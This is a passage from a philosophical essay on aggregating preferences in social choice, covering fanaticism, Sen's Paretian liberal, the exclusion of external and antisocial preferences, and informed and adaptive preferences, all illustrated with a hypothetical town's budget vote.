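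Both objections depend on the stake being infinite. If it is enormous but finite, opposed stakes have a definite sum, and halving a stake's probability halves its expected value.

### From ordinary principles to fanaticism

Decision theorists use "fanaticism" differently from Hare. For them, a fanatic thinks that for any certain good and any probability, however small, there is some finite prize so great that this chance of winning it is better than the certain good. Suppose humanity could be sure of hundreds of millions of years of peace and happiness. A fanatic would give this up for a one in 10^100 chance of a sufficiently better future, even if losing the bet meant the immediate end of all life on Earth.

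Few people find this attractive, but in recent years philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson in 2022, have argued that it follows from principles most people accept. One such argument goes in small steps. Suppose the town can spare 100 people a painful illness for certain. A 99% chance of sparing 1,000 would surely be better. If so, it also seems better to replace that prize with a 99% chance of sparing 10,000, which brings the overall chance to just over 98%. Each further step multiplies the number of people by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 1,375 steps, the chance of sparing anyone is below one in a million, and the number of people who would be spared has 1,378 digits.

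The argument uses three principles:

1. For any guaranteed benefit, a 99% chance of some much larger benefit is better.
2. If one gamble is better than another, a 99% chance of the first is better than a 99% chance of the second.
3. If one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Together they imply that the last gamble is better than sparing 100 people for certain. The steps can continue below one in a million, to any probability above zero.

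Rejecting the third principle is costly. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. She would then have C again and be three pennies poorer.

A person can reject the first principle by having bounded utility, meaning that no outcome has a utility above some limit. Suppose that Dee's limit is 1,000 and that saving a very large number of souls for certain is worth 995 to her. A 99% chance of saving more is worth at most 990, so she will refuse it however many more souls it would save. Bounded utility is compatible with expected utility theory and stops her from being a fanatic, but it makes her strangely timid.

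Her position on the scale can also depend on events that seem irrelevant. If the limit applies to the total number of souls ever saved, then the value of saving one more today depends on how many people the priests of ancient Egypt saved. It seems odd that Dee would need to know about ancient Egypt to decide how much her neighbour's soul matters. A limit on how bad outcomes can be is even harder to accept, because beyond some point additional torture would count for almost nothing. Chappell follows Parfit in denying that the badness of suffering has such a limit.

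Alternatively, Dee could ignore any probability below, say, one in a million. But then she would ignore a one in two million risk of causing a death every time she took it, and after ten million times, the chance that she had caused at least one death would be over 99%. Ignoring small probabilities also violates the second principle if that principle is applied enough times. Dee could prefer saving ten people to saving one, yet be indifferent between a one in two million chance of each.

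Fanaticism has its own difficulties with repeated bets. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. She saves 2 people if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number saved, so the expected number is infinite, although every actual result is finite. If the value of saving people has no limit, she should prefer a new game to any result she gets, so every result would disappoint her even though she was glad to play.

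Some philosophers therefore take the middle position that rational people may differ in how willing they are to bet on tiny chances, but that the most extreme willingness and unwillingness are both mistaken. That seems sensible, given how bad the alternatives are. It also means that two residents of the town could both reason well and still treat remote possibilities very differently.

### Fanatics and the groups they belong to

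If Dee spends her own savings on a tiny chance of salvation, she bears most of the cost. But if the town makes decisions by adding up everyone's utilities, Ann, Ben and Cal may have to pay for the same bet, although none of them would choose it themselves.

Suppose Dee's utility has no limit and the clerk gives her a person weight of 1/1,000. She thinks a new rite has a one in a billion chance of saving an enormous number of souls. Culture has about 16 points from the other residents, so the rite beats it only if those souls are worth more than about 16 trillion points on Dee's scale. Because her utility is unlimited, some number of souls is worth that much to her. Reducing her person weight raises that number, but a large enough number always exists while her weight is above zero. So if every other resident's utility is bounded, any positive weight on Dee's fanatical objective makes the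 whole town's objective fanatical too.

A weight of zero would stop this, but the Pareto principle rules it out. If Ann, Ben and Cal don't care which of two prayers the priest says, the town has to let Dee choose, even if she chooses by betting on a one in a billion chance.

Bounding Dee's utility removes fanaticism from her own choices but doesn't stop her preferences from outweighing her neighbours'. Her 900 may already be close to the highest number on her scale, and the clerk still has to compare that scale with Ben's. Whether a common rule for rescaling or capping can do this is a separate question. A parallel problem, also separate, arises with a moral theory that hardly anyone believes but on which the stakes are enormous.

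A group can also be fanatical when none of its members are. Bounding each person's utility bounds the sum if the population is fixed, but not if a gamble might affect any number of people. In that case, a tiny chance of helping a vast population can outweigh a certain benefit to a small one.

### How common such weights are

In a 1997 paper, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term protected values for things people say they would never trade away. They used questionnaires to ask people whether any benefit could be great enough to justify acts such as destroying natural forests. People who said no tended to think a small violation was as wrong as a large one, and to care more about their own part in the act than about how much of it happened overall.

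Neither attitude is easy to represent in a goal vector. Someone who refuses to cut down a forest might also refuse to cut down one tree to stop a rival from felling a thousand. She objects to doing the cutting herself, so giving forests infinite weight would wrongly imply that she wants to save as many trees as possible, whatever else is lost.

In 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firmly people hold such values. When asked to think of cases in which the benefits might justify a violation, some people stopped claiming that nothing could. People were also more willing to compromise when the harm to the protected value was small or unlikely and the benefit was large. These results are a reason to question people before recording a value as absolute. But the questions were hypothetical, and a person who compromises in a questionnaire may not do so when a real forest is at risk.

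In 2025, the Pew Research Center reported on surveys of adults in 36 countries, carried out mostly in 2024. In most of those countries, about half of adults or more said there is definitely or probably life after death. These findings might seem to suggest that weights like Dee's are widespread.

From these answers the clerk learns something about people's credences but very little about their weights. A believer may think that everyone goes to heaven, or that only a person's own conduct matters, and in either case the town's rite changes nothing. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in life after death, and thinks there is then a 10% chance that rites affect what happens there and a 5% chance that the town's money would make the difference. The product is 0.004, so even with a stake of 1,000, her weight on the rite is only 4, less than Ben's 7 for culture.

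Most believers also save for retirement, go to concerts and want good hospitals. This is some evidence that salvation doesn't override everything else for them, but it isn't conclusive, since people often fail to live up to what they sincerely think most important. To find people like Dee, researchers would have to ask survey respondents what they would give up, and for what chance of success.

A rare preference can still decide the outcome for the whole town if its weight is large enough. If one resident in 10,000 wanted the rite and everyone else were like Ben, her weight of 900 would lose badly to culture, and she would need about 70,000 to win. Someone like Eve, whose entry is infinite, would win in a town of any size.

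## Leaving out preferences because of what they are about, from 1970

The clerk could look at what Dee's number is about instead of limiting how large it can be. Nine-tenths of Dee's stake concerns other people's souls, and the town might decide that such preferences don't count, however strong they are. In 1970, Amartya Sen showed that preferences about other people's lives can cause trouble even when they are mild. His example has only two people, who agree about which of them should read a book.

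### Two neighbours and one book

In Chang's account of the example, two neighbours might read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One is a prude, who would rather not read it but would mind even more if his lewd neighbour did. The neighbour would like to read it, but would get more pleasure from the thought of the prude being shocked by it. Sen used only the order of their preferences, and the numbers below are one set that fits that order.

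| | Prude reads | Neighbour reads | Nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude, about his own reading | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude, about his neighbour's reading | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Neighbour, about his own reading | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour, about the prude's reading | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total without external preferences | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If all preferences count, the prude should read the book. If only each man's preferences about his own reading count, the neighbour should read it, which seems the more liberal result. But both men would rather the prude read it. The prude scores −1 if he reads it himself and −3 if the neighbour does, while the neighbour scores 3 if the prude reads it and 1 if he reads it himself. Leaving out external preferences therefore violates even the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone prefers one option to another.

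Sen stated the problem in terms of rights, without adding up preferences. Suppose each man has a right to decide what he himself reads. The neighbour would rather read the book than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so it is better that he reads it. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, and that choice is his, so it is better that nobody does. By the Pareto principle, it is better that the prude reads it than that the neighbour does, because both men prefer this. Each outcome is then worse than one of the others, so none is best. Sen called this the impossibility of a Paretian liberal, and concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

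In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people should be free to trade their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if his neighbour promised not to, and both would be glad of the deal. Sen replied that the neighbour might have no way of checking that the prude had read it. He also thought that someone who believed in minding his own business might refuse the deal even if it would make him happier. Chang answers that the two men would then no longer both prefer the prude to read it, all things considered, so the Pareto principle wouldn't apply. A liberal should let a man give up some happiness on principle.

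Gibbard's solution works for people who can make a deal, but Ann has made no deal with Dee. If the clerk ignores external preferences, she has to restate the Pareto principle so that it covers only what people want for their own lives. As long as those preferences satisfy expected utility theory, Harsanyi's theorem still leads to a weighted sum, and the circle disappears. But the clerk can no longer promise the residents that the town will do whatever they all want.

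### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a different reason for ignoring external preferences. In 1977, he argued that the only defensible form of utilitarianism would count personal preferences alone. One of his examples, which Chang discusses, is a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant's support for the policy is a personal preference if it comes from wanting a better chance of admission, and an external one if it comes from despising black people. Dworkin also classed kindly preferences as external if they were about what other people should have.

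Dworkin thought utilitarianism owed much of its appeal to treating everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on whether other people like or respect him. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

Suppose seven people are choosing between a football pitch and a bandstand. Two want to play football and three want to hear the band. The other two would use neither, but they admire footballers and vote for the pitch, which wins by four votes to three. If only personal preferences counted, the bandstand would win by three votes to two.

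The seven people in the example have cast one vote each, although the players' wishes may seem to count twice, once through their own votes and once through their admirers'. In a 1979 reply to Dworkin, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said that ignoring external preferences looked more like undercounting, because people who hold them would lose part of their say. Hart was right as far as the voting goes, because Dworkin's rule would leave the two admirers with no vote.

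Dworkin's complaint is stronger when the clerk adds utilities. Suppose one player gains 10 points from the pitch, and each of his two admirers gains half as much as he does, or 5 points. His enjoyment then adds 20 points to the total, while an equally keen player with no admirers adds only 10. If he instead had two people who disliked him, and each lost 5 points, his enjoyment would add nothing. Counting external preferences therefore has the same effect as giving popular people larger person weights and unpopular people smaller ones, even though the clerk has set every person weight at 1.

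This is a good reason to worry about favouritism and prejudice, but it doesn't apply very well to Dee. Ann puts no value on the rite, so counting Dee's concern for Ann's soul adds a wish about Ann that Ann doesn't have, rather than counting one of Ann's own wishes twice.

Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument. The fuller argument used the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Dworkin thought that utilitarians, who count everyone equally, could not consistently be neutral towards such a preference.

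Chang finds this argument too broad. It would also exclude the preferences of people who accept John Rawls's theory of justice, which is egalitarian but not utilitarian. There is also no strict contradiction, since a utilitarian can think a theory false, argue against it, and still count what its believers want. But he then becomes a kind of political pollster, who may have to make some people's lives worse to satisfy opinions he considers baseless, simply because they are popular or strongly held. Chang agrees with Dworkin that external preferences shouldn't justify such sacrifices, but his reason is that counting them fails to show equal concern for the people who would be made worse off.

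### Malice and goodwill

Harsanyi originally proposed a narrower exclusion. In the paper that Sen and Williams reprinted, he said that social utility must leave out clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning might not be enough, since a sadist may know all the facts, reason carefully and still want to hurt someone.

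His justification was that, in utilitarian theory, moral commitments to others rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt somebody else out of malice. Someone with malicious wishes still belongs to the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality. The clerk should therefore give full weight to a sadist's wish for a decent hospital and no weight to his wish to see a neighbour suffer.

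In 1979, Sen compared two cases that show what the exclusion changes. In one, a government taxes a rich man to help a poor man. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, and the poor man enjoys it. Suppose each man's utility is the same in both cases. Someone who looks only at utilities has to judge the cases equally good. Harsanyi could prefer the tax, because he would not count the torturer's pleasure. The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart held the opposite view, that no pleasure is bad in itself. He thought people find sadism repugnant because sadists nearly always do harm, and the victims' suffering already counts against the sadists.

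It is often hard to tell whether a preference is antisocial. Two people might support the same tax on the rich, one out of envy and the other out of a sense of justice. Somebody who wants higher status may not be able to say how this differs from wanting other people to have lower status. Harsanyi found no clear criterion in an earlier attempt by the German philosopher Leonard Nelson to separate legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. He said a satisfactory theory of the subject would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion.

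Dee wants to save her neighbours from something terrible, so her concern for their souls isn't malicious. Harsanyi's exclusion would leave her 900 untouched, and his reason for it even counts slightly in her favour, since her preference comes from the sort of goodwill he was appealing to. Excluding her preference takes a rule as broad as Dworkin's. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had adopted Dworkin's position and wanted to exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

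### Filtering preferences or filtering results

In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) distinguished input filters from output filters. The clerk applies an input filter by removing certain preferences before adding up the rest, and an output filter by leaving everyone's preferences alone but refusing to consider certain results. Individual rights usually work as output filters. If the town's constitution forbade spending on religion, for example, the clerk would cross the rite off the list of programmes, whatever its score.

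Dee's concern for souls could still influence the town's decision after that. Suppose the health programme would pay for a hospital chaplain, and Dee thinks he might save a few of her neighbours' souls. If this adds 4 points to her weight on health, health rises from 15 to 19 and beats culture's 17. An output filter allows this because it leaves her numbers in the calculation. An input filter would remove those 4 points as well, but it would leave the rite on the list for anyone who wanted it for their own sake.

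Dworkin saw rights as a practical substitute for an input filter. A ballot paper doesn't show whether a vote expresses a personal preference or an external one, but a right can rule out in advance the kinds of decision that external preferences are likely to produce. Goodin thought this was not enough. In the version of the essay in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, he argued that a government can disrespect people through the motives it takes into account, as well as through what it does. If a council weighs the pleasure that some residents would get from humiliating a neighbour, it insults him even if his rights then protect him.

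Goodin also tried to show that laundering could respect people's own preferences. Some people wish they didn't have certain desires, and the clerk can ignore those desires at their request. Others may agree to drop their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. He even argued that sadists have a deeper reason to want their victims treated with dignity. A sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist's pleasure depends on that recognition.

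The argument about sadists is ingenious, but sadists could easily escape it by wanting society to respect everyone except their victims. Mutual restraint is more promising. If a rival sect wanted to spend the town's money on a rite that Dee believed would damn people, she might gladly agree that nobody's views about other people's souls should count. But Dee has no rival in the town, so she would lose 810 points by agreeing and gain nothing. She also doesn't wish she cared less about her neighbours. Goodin's other ground was Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy, which doesn't apply to her. The clerk would therefore have difficulty justifying the exclusion to Dee by appealing to anything she wants.

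### The rite without Dee's concern for others

Suppose the clerk excludes all external preferences anyway. Only the 100 points of Dee's stake that concern her own soul remain, so her weight on the rite falls from 900 to 0.9 × 100 = 90. If all the other numbers in the table are personal, health still has 15 points and culture 17, so the rite wins by 73.

The rite's lead is much smaller now, and 13 neighbours like Ben would be enough to outweigh Dee, instead of 129. But the town has only three other residents, and the rite still beats culture unless Dee's stake in her own soul is below about 19.

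The exclusion fails here because it deals with only one of the possible faults in Dee's number. The remaining 90 is still in a unit that nobody has compared with Ben's and depends on a credence of 0.9 that nobody can test. Oddly, the clerk would also reduce the influence of a believer who worries about her neighbours but not that of a completely selfish one. If Dee cared only about herself and put her whole stake of 1,000 on her own soul, none of it would be external and the rite would keep its 900 points.

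If the ceremony were private, Ann could stay at home and avoid taking part in a rite she doesn't want. But she would still lose the health programme, because the town would be spending its only budget on Dee's soul.

### What else the exclusion removes

Suppose 3 of Ben's 7 points for culture come from wanting his neighbours to enjoy the concerts. Excluding external preferences lowers culture from 17 to 14. If the rite were off the list, the town would choose health, which has 15 points, because Ben's preference was partly generous. The preferences of people who want fair trials for strangers, or an end to slavery, would also be excluded.

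Defenders of the exclusion can reply that other people's interests will count anyway. If Cal enjoys concerts, his enjoyment is already in his own goal vector, and the clerk doesn't need Ben to add it again. An enslaved person's wish to be free also counts at full strength without help from abolitionists. This reply is good when everyone affected has a goal vector, but animals, future generations and anybody else the clerk doesn't ask may depend entirely on other people's concern for them. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, points out that people disagree about whose interests society should consider, including those of future generations and other forms of life. If the clerk discards these views as external, her own list of who has a goal vector decides whose interests count.

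Personal and external preferences can also be hard to separate. Dworkin suggested that even an ascetic's preference to consume less so that other people can have more should not count, because it depends on an external preference. Chang thinks this goes too far. If the ascetic's reasons for consuming less don't count, a planner ought in theory to encourage him to consume more, and to encourage environmentalists to spend less time recycling, since the satisfaction they get from it comes from their political beliefs. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the example of an opera singer who performs because she likes to please an audience. If that pleasure didn't count and the fee alone wasn't enough to persuade her, the planner would have to conclude that she shouldn't sing.

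Chang proposes counting moral and religious convictions when they shape how someone wants to live, but not when they are about how other people should live. If someone objects to pornography, her wish not to see it in the street counts, but her wish that nobody look at it in private does not. In the town example, Dee's wish to fast counts, but her wish that Ann should fast does not.

The distinction is sensible, but Dee could describe many of her external preferences as personal ones. Suppose she says that she couldn't be happy in heaven without her neighbours. Their salvation is then part of what she wants for her own existence, and she could reasonably ask the clerk to put all 810 points back. Chang notes that Dworkin never said exactly what a personal good is. If it can include the satisfaction of seeing an external preference fulfilled, every external preference is also a personal one.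 Dworkin needs a narrower definition, perhaps limited to a person's own physical and sensory experiences. But under that definition, the fate of Dee's own soul might not count as personal either. The clerk would then remove the remaining 90 points as well, because the definition would exclude religion from people's personal lives.

### Making everyone worse off

In work published from 1999, Kaplow and Shavell made the more general objection that any standard giving weight to something other than people's utilities will sometimes recommend an option everyone thinks is worse. They applied this to every principle of fairness. A rule against counting external preferences is such a principle, because it makes the subject of a preference matter as well as its strength.

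Suppose a fairness principle ranks one outcome above another, even though each person has exactly the same utility in both. Then suppose everyone gets an extra penny in the lower-ranked outcome. If a penny each is too little to change the ranking, the principle still favours the higher-ranked outcome, although everyone would be better off in the lower-ranked one. From this, Kaplow and Shavell concluded that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle should give up fairness principles altogether and count all preferences, including objectionable ones.

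Chang replies that a fairness principle can give way whenever everyone prefers the same outcome, because its purpose is to settle conflicts between people and in that case there is no conflict. He describes a method for ranking outcomes that starts from a fairness ranking and changes it wherever it would violate the Pareto principle.

In the book example, the fairness ranking might leave out external preferences. It would then place the neighbour reading the book first, nobody reading it second and the prude reading it last. The next step is to move any outcome that everybody prefers to the top one above it. Both men would rather the prude read the book than the neighbour, so the prude reading it moves to the top. The final order is the prude reading it, then the neighbour reading it, then nobody reading it. This order respects their unanimous preference and contains no circle.

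Kaplow and Shavell thought it odd that a trivial change in the facts could make a fairness principle stop applying. Suppose a reform benefits everyone, though one man gains only a penny. Under Chang's method, it passes whatever people's motives are. If the reform costs the man a penny instead, external preferences no longer count in its favour, and it may fail. Chang answers that the difference is important even if the sums are tiny, because in the second case somebody has to lose something so that other people can satisfy their preferences about him.

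The method's ranking of two outcomes can also depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the neighbour moves abroad and can't read the book. Now either the prude reads it or nobody does. The men disagree about which is better, so the fairness ranking applies, and it favours nobody reading the book. While the neighbour was at home, the method ranked these two outcomes the opposite way. Many theorists require that the ranking of two options never depend on whether a third is available. Chang accepts that his method breaks this requirement, but thinks it is too strict because it rules out rights that people can trade. He seems to be right in this example, since the prude was willing to read the book only to keep it from his neighbour, and has no reason to read it once his neighbour has gone.

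Chang's reply shows that the clerk can exclude external preferences without ever making everybody worse off, but she must count them again when everyone agrees, and she must accept some jumps and reversals in her rankings. The method doesn't change the result in the town, because Dee prefers the rite and the others don't. The ranking without external preferences therefore stands, with the rite at the top on 90 points.

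How the clerk explains the exclusion may also matter to Dee. Chang quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who argued that leaving a preference out means denying that the person has a claim on society to fulfil it, not that fulfilling it would be good for the person. The clerk can tell Dee that she may be right about what matters most, but that Ann still doesn't have to pay for it.

### Who chooses the filter

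Manski distrusts the people who usually decide which preferences to leave out. He complains that moral philosophers have long told societies what to value, whether or not their members agree. He thinks economists have often done much the same by assuming that people care only about their own consumption and leisure. He wants welfare economics to include the full range of what people actually want.

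That includes social preferences, which are about how things are distributed among other people, and deontological preferences, which are about actions themselves as well as their results. Someone might want a tax system that treats similar people alike, or courts that follow a fair procedure, even if this did nothing for her own income or safety. Manski acknowledges that some people want to discriminate against others, and says that the economic idea of personal welfare sets no limits on what a person may want. He aims to clarify the problem and doesn't recommend a particular formula. But if the clerk took his advice and added everything up, Dee would have her 900 back, and a racist's preferences would count alongside an abolitionist's.

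The residents could instead choose the filter themselves, which sounds more democratic. Most people probably care more about running their own lives than about running other people's, so if they bargained over the rules, many would give up their preferences about others to protect those about themselves. A majority might support excluding all external preferences, or only hostile ones. In the town, Ann, Ben and Cal could pass the broader rule by three votes to one. But if their own preferences are all personal, they would give up nothing, while Dee would lose nine-tenths of what she cares about. She could fairly say she had been outvoted, and a town with three Dees and one Ann would vote the other way. Some people have suggested changing extrapolated volition to give each person a say over preferences that concern her, which would at least protect Ann in both towns.

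The clerk also has to find out which preferences are external, and the answer may depend on where she asks. Goodin cites anthropologists who watched villagers in Thailand decide on public works. The villagers often voted differently from how they had said they would, and they cared more about the good of the community as the discussion went on. He also cites American research suggesting that voters respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances. Goodin took both findings as evidence that people launder their own preferences when they act as citizens, holding back the selfish ones.

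If he is right, people at a public meeting tend to express the preferences that Dworkin wanted to leave out. A clerk who collected goal vectors at a meeting and removed the external preferences might have little left, whereas the same residents might give her mostly personal preferences if she asked them at home. The evidence is decades old and concerns voting on public projects and candidates, so it is a weak guide to how people would fill in a list of weighted goals.

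Goodin proposed a more modest change for actual governments. Parliaments already have rules against insulting the monarch or other members, and they could extend those rules to cover insults to citizens. Legislators could then no longer give contempt for a minority as an official reason for a law, although they could still vote for the law. He admitted that this would be little more than a polite fiction, but thought it would still protect people's self-respect. In the town, nobody could argue for the rite by calling Ann a sinner, but Dee could still submit her 900.

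Manski adds that people may have preferences about how society combines their preferences. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each feel strongly that nobody's beliefs about souls should decide how the town spends its money. That is a preference about what Dee may do with her share of the decision, so Dworkin's rule would exclude it along with Dee's own preference. If the clerk includes both, Ann, Ben and Cal need a total of more than 883 points to stop the rite.

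## Replacing actual goals with informed ones, from 1979

Most of Dee's 900 would disappear if she lost her faith in the rite. The clerk could therefore replace residents' current goals with the ones they would have if they knew more and thought more carefully. Philosophers call these informed preferences. Richard Brandt gave a detailed method for finding them in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), and several other writers proposed their own over the next few years. Any such method must start from a view about which parts of a goal vector can be mistaken.

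### What can be wrong with a goal

Dee wants the rite because she thinks it saves souls, and she wants to save souls for its own sake. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that reason could criticise people's beliefs and their choice of means, but never a final goal, something a person wants for its own sake. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. A clerk who agrees with Hume may correct Dee's credence of 0.9, because that is a belief about the world, but must leave her stake of 1,000 unchanged.

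In 1984, Parfit answered this view with an imaginary man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he doesn't mind pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and that he will be the one who feels it. He has no false beliefs, and he chooses well given what he wants. Parfit still thought the preference irrational, because the fact that a pain comes on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

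Tomasik gives a similar example of a pig whose only strong desire is to be tortured, although torture makes it suffer terribly and gives it no pleasure. Such a desire might arise if a signal from the emotional part of the brain were reversed on its way to the part that controls behaviour. If Parfit and Tomasik are right, some stakes need correcting as well as some credences.

Anti-realists about value disagree with Parfit. They hold that nothing is worth wanting independently of what people actually value, so a goal can be judged only by standards its owner accepts. The philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man this way in 2009, arguing that if his attitudes were fully consistent, he would be very strange but not mistaken. An anti-realist clerk may remove a craving from an addict's goal vector if the addict wishes he didn't have it, but she has no grounds for a correction he would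 still reject once he understood it.

Even then, she may not know whether someone's endorsement settles the matter. Suppose a woman who is terrified of open spaces builds her life around happy moments close to home. She may sincerely approve of this goal and still have adopted it to cope with her fear.

Dee's stake is easy to defend on any of these views. If souls can be lost forever, it makes sense to care about that enormously. She would be more like the Tuesday man if she cared only about the souls of people born on even-numbered days. The more doubtful part of her 900 is her credence, which even Hume would let the clerk correct.

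### Ways of finding informed preferences

A person may reach for a glass because she thinks it contains water when it contains bleach. Giving her the glass would not give her what she wants. Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions behind full-information theories. One is that what is good for someone depends on what does or could move her. The other is that her motives are more trustworthy when she understands the facts.

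Brandt called his method cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, while nobody praises her, blames her or tells her what to value. Brandt considered any desire that survives this rational. A man who grew up poor, for example, may still hoard money at seventy. If he thinks often enough about the size of his pension and how little he enjoys his savings, the urge may fade. If it doesn't, Brandt would count it as rational.

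Velleman (1988) notes that the patient has to consider all available relevant information. Brandt defined available information as the science of the day, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. He defined information as relevant if thinking about it would change what the patient wants.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this method separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. The objection seems fair. Whether the old man's urge fades may depend on how deeply his childhood affected him, which has little to do with whether hoarding makes sense.

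Harsanyi's 1982 version, which involves no therapy, distinguishes the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In his theory, only true preferences belong in the social sum.

Both accounts face the difficulty that a fully informed person has different needs from the actual person. In an article co-written for the forum LessWrong, crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser and asking what it would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveller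 called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

Rosati (1995) called accounts of this kind "Ideal Advisor" theories. She noted that they need refining, because a fully informed person might want herself to want things that are no part of her own good. Dee's adviser, for instance, might want her to give up everything for her neighbours. This is again the problem of external preferences, which more information does not remove.

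Informed preferences appeal to people who want governments to be neutral. Voorhoeve writes in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that the philosopher Richard Arneson recommended them in 1990 because they don't require the state to say what a good life is. Arneson compared a person's good to an empty basket that she fills with her own considered judgements. More recently, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* argues that economists are justified in relying on informed preferences despite serious conceptual and practical difficulties. It distinguishes informed preferences from both actual and ideal ones.

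### Preferences that adapt to poor options

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People also stop wanting what they can't have, often without noticing. Elster distinguished these adaptive preferences from preferences that change through experience or because people deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended. One sign of adaptation is that the old desire returns when the option becomes available again.

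An adaptive preference can make a weight too small. Suppose the town's clinic closed when Ben was a boy, and he gradually stopped thinking of health care as something a town might provide. If the clinic had stayed open, he would have given health 6 points instead of 3. With the rite off the list, health would then total 18 points and rank above culture, which has 17.

Telling Ben more about clinics may not restore the missing points, since he could know everything about them and still not be interested, so the clerk has to ask how his preference came about. Voorhoeve agrees that coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment might discredit the preferences they produce. But somebody then has to decide which environments are unduly limiting, and everyone's circumstances limit what they learn to want. Raising Ben's 3 to a 6 would also imply that he is wrong to be content.

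Dee's faith might have a similar history. Perhaps she turned to the next world because she had so little in this one. That would be a reason to improve her life, but it wouldn't show that her belief is false or that her hope should count for less.

### Which informed self?

Even with perfect methods, the clerk may find that a resident has several informed selves. Voorhoeve imagines Paul, an artist who might become a banker and change his values in the process. On a scale where Paul's worst prospect is 0 and his best is 1, he now rates life as a struggling artist at 0.8 and life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3. If he makes the change, he may rate his life as a banker at 1. Both judgements can be fully informed and free of coercion.

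If the clerk uses the 0.3, she will judge Paul's later life by values he no longer holds. If she uses the 1, she will ignore his present interest in what sort of person he becomes. Voorhoeve concludes that any measure based on satisfying preferences has a serious drawback here. He suggests exploring a list of goods that people with many different views of welfare can recognise as valuable.

The philosopher David Sobel raised a related group of objections in 1994, which crazy88 summarises. A person's ideal adviser at one time may disagree with their ideal adviser at another, and combining their advice requires a common unit for comparing the two. The town's problem of interpersonal comparison therefore also arises for a single resident.

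Sobel also argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may spoil the experience of another. A woman who remembers years of war can't find out what a sheltered life is like for someone who has never seen fighting. Her adviser might have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser might look down on the actual woman's limited life and wrongly conclude that the woman would be better off dead.

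Sobel, in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), raises the deeper worry that the limitations full information removes play a fundamental part in shaping people's capacity to value things. Someone with only one life, for example, may treasure a marriage in a way that someone with memories of a thousand lives cannot. Rosati drew the related conclusion that if becoming fully informed would turn a person into somebody very different, it is unclear why that other person's wishes should determine what is good for her.

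One reply is to replace the single adviser with a parliament. In the model crazy88 describes, many versions of a person develop along different paths, and some of them become members who vote and make trades. Nobody has to live several lives, so the problems with memory disappear, and voting gives the members a way to reach a decision. But no member can compare her own life with all the others, and choosing the members is difficult. If most of a person's possible paths led to madness, a random selection would fill the parliament mostly with mad members.

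Another reply is that the clerk needs only a reasonable estimate of the good, not a definition of it. She can see that the woman with the glass of bleach wants water, without having to imagine what the woman would learn from a thousand lifetimes. This seems right for small corrections. Sobel's and Rosati's objections become serious when the informed person has to differ greatly from the actual one. Tomasik also accepts that different procedures can give significantly different results, but still thinks choosing a plausible one is better than using none.

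But why should better-informed wishes have more authority? The answer would be easy if information helped people detect truths about value that exist independently of them. *Against Utilitarianism* points out, in a note on Sobel's paper, that defenders of these theories typically think instead that a person's informed response is what makes something good for her. They could answer that people generally care about not being mistaken, and so already have a reason to defer to their informed selves. That would satisfy an anti-realist, but it wouldn't help with someone who has thought about the matter and prefers to keep her faith.

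### What an informed Dee would believe

Informed preferences make it easy to handle the man who wants the town to buy him a medicine that doesn't work. The clerk can show him the trial results, and once he is less confident that it works, the weight on the medicine falls too.

In the same calculation for Dee, her stake is 1,000 and culture has 17 points, so the rite loses only if her informed credence is below 0.017, or about 1 in 59. If the clerk also excludes her concern for other people's souls, her stake falls to 100 and the threshold rises to 0.17.

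No trial can show whether the rite saves souls, so the clerk has to decide what being informed means in this case.

| What "informed" means | Dee's weight on the rite | Winner |
|---|---|---|
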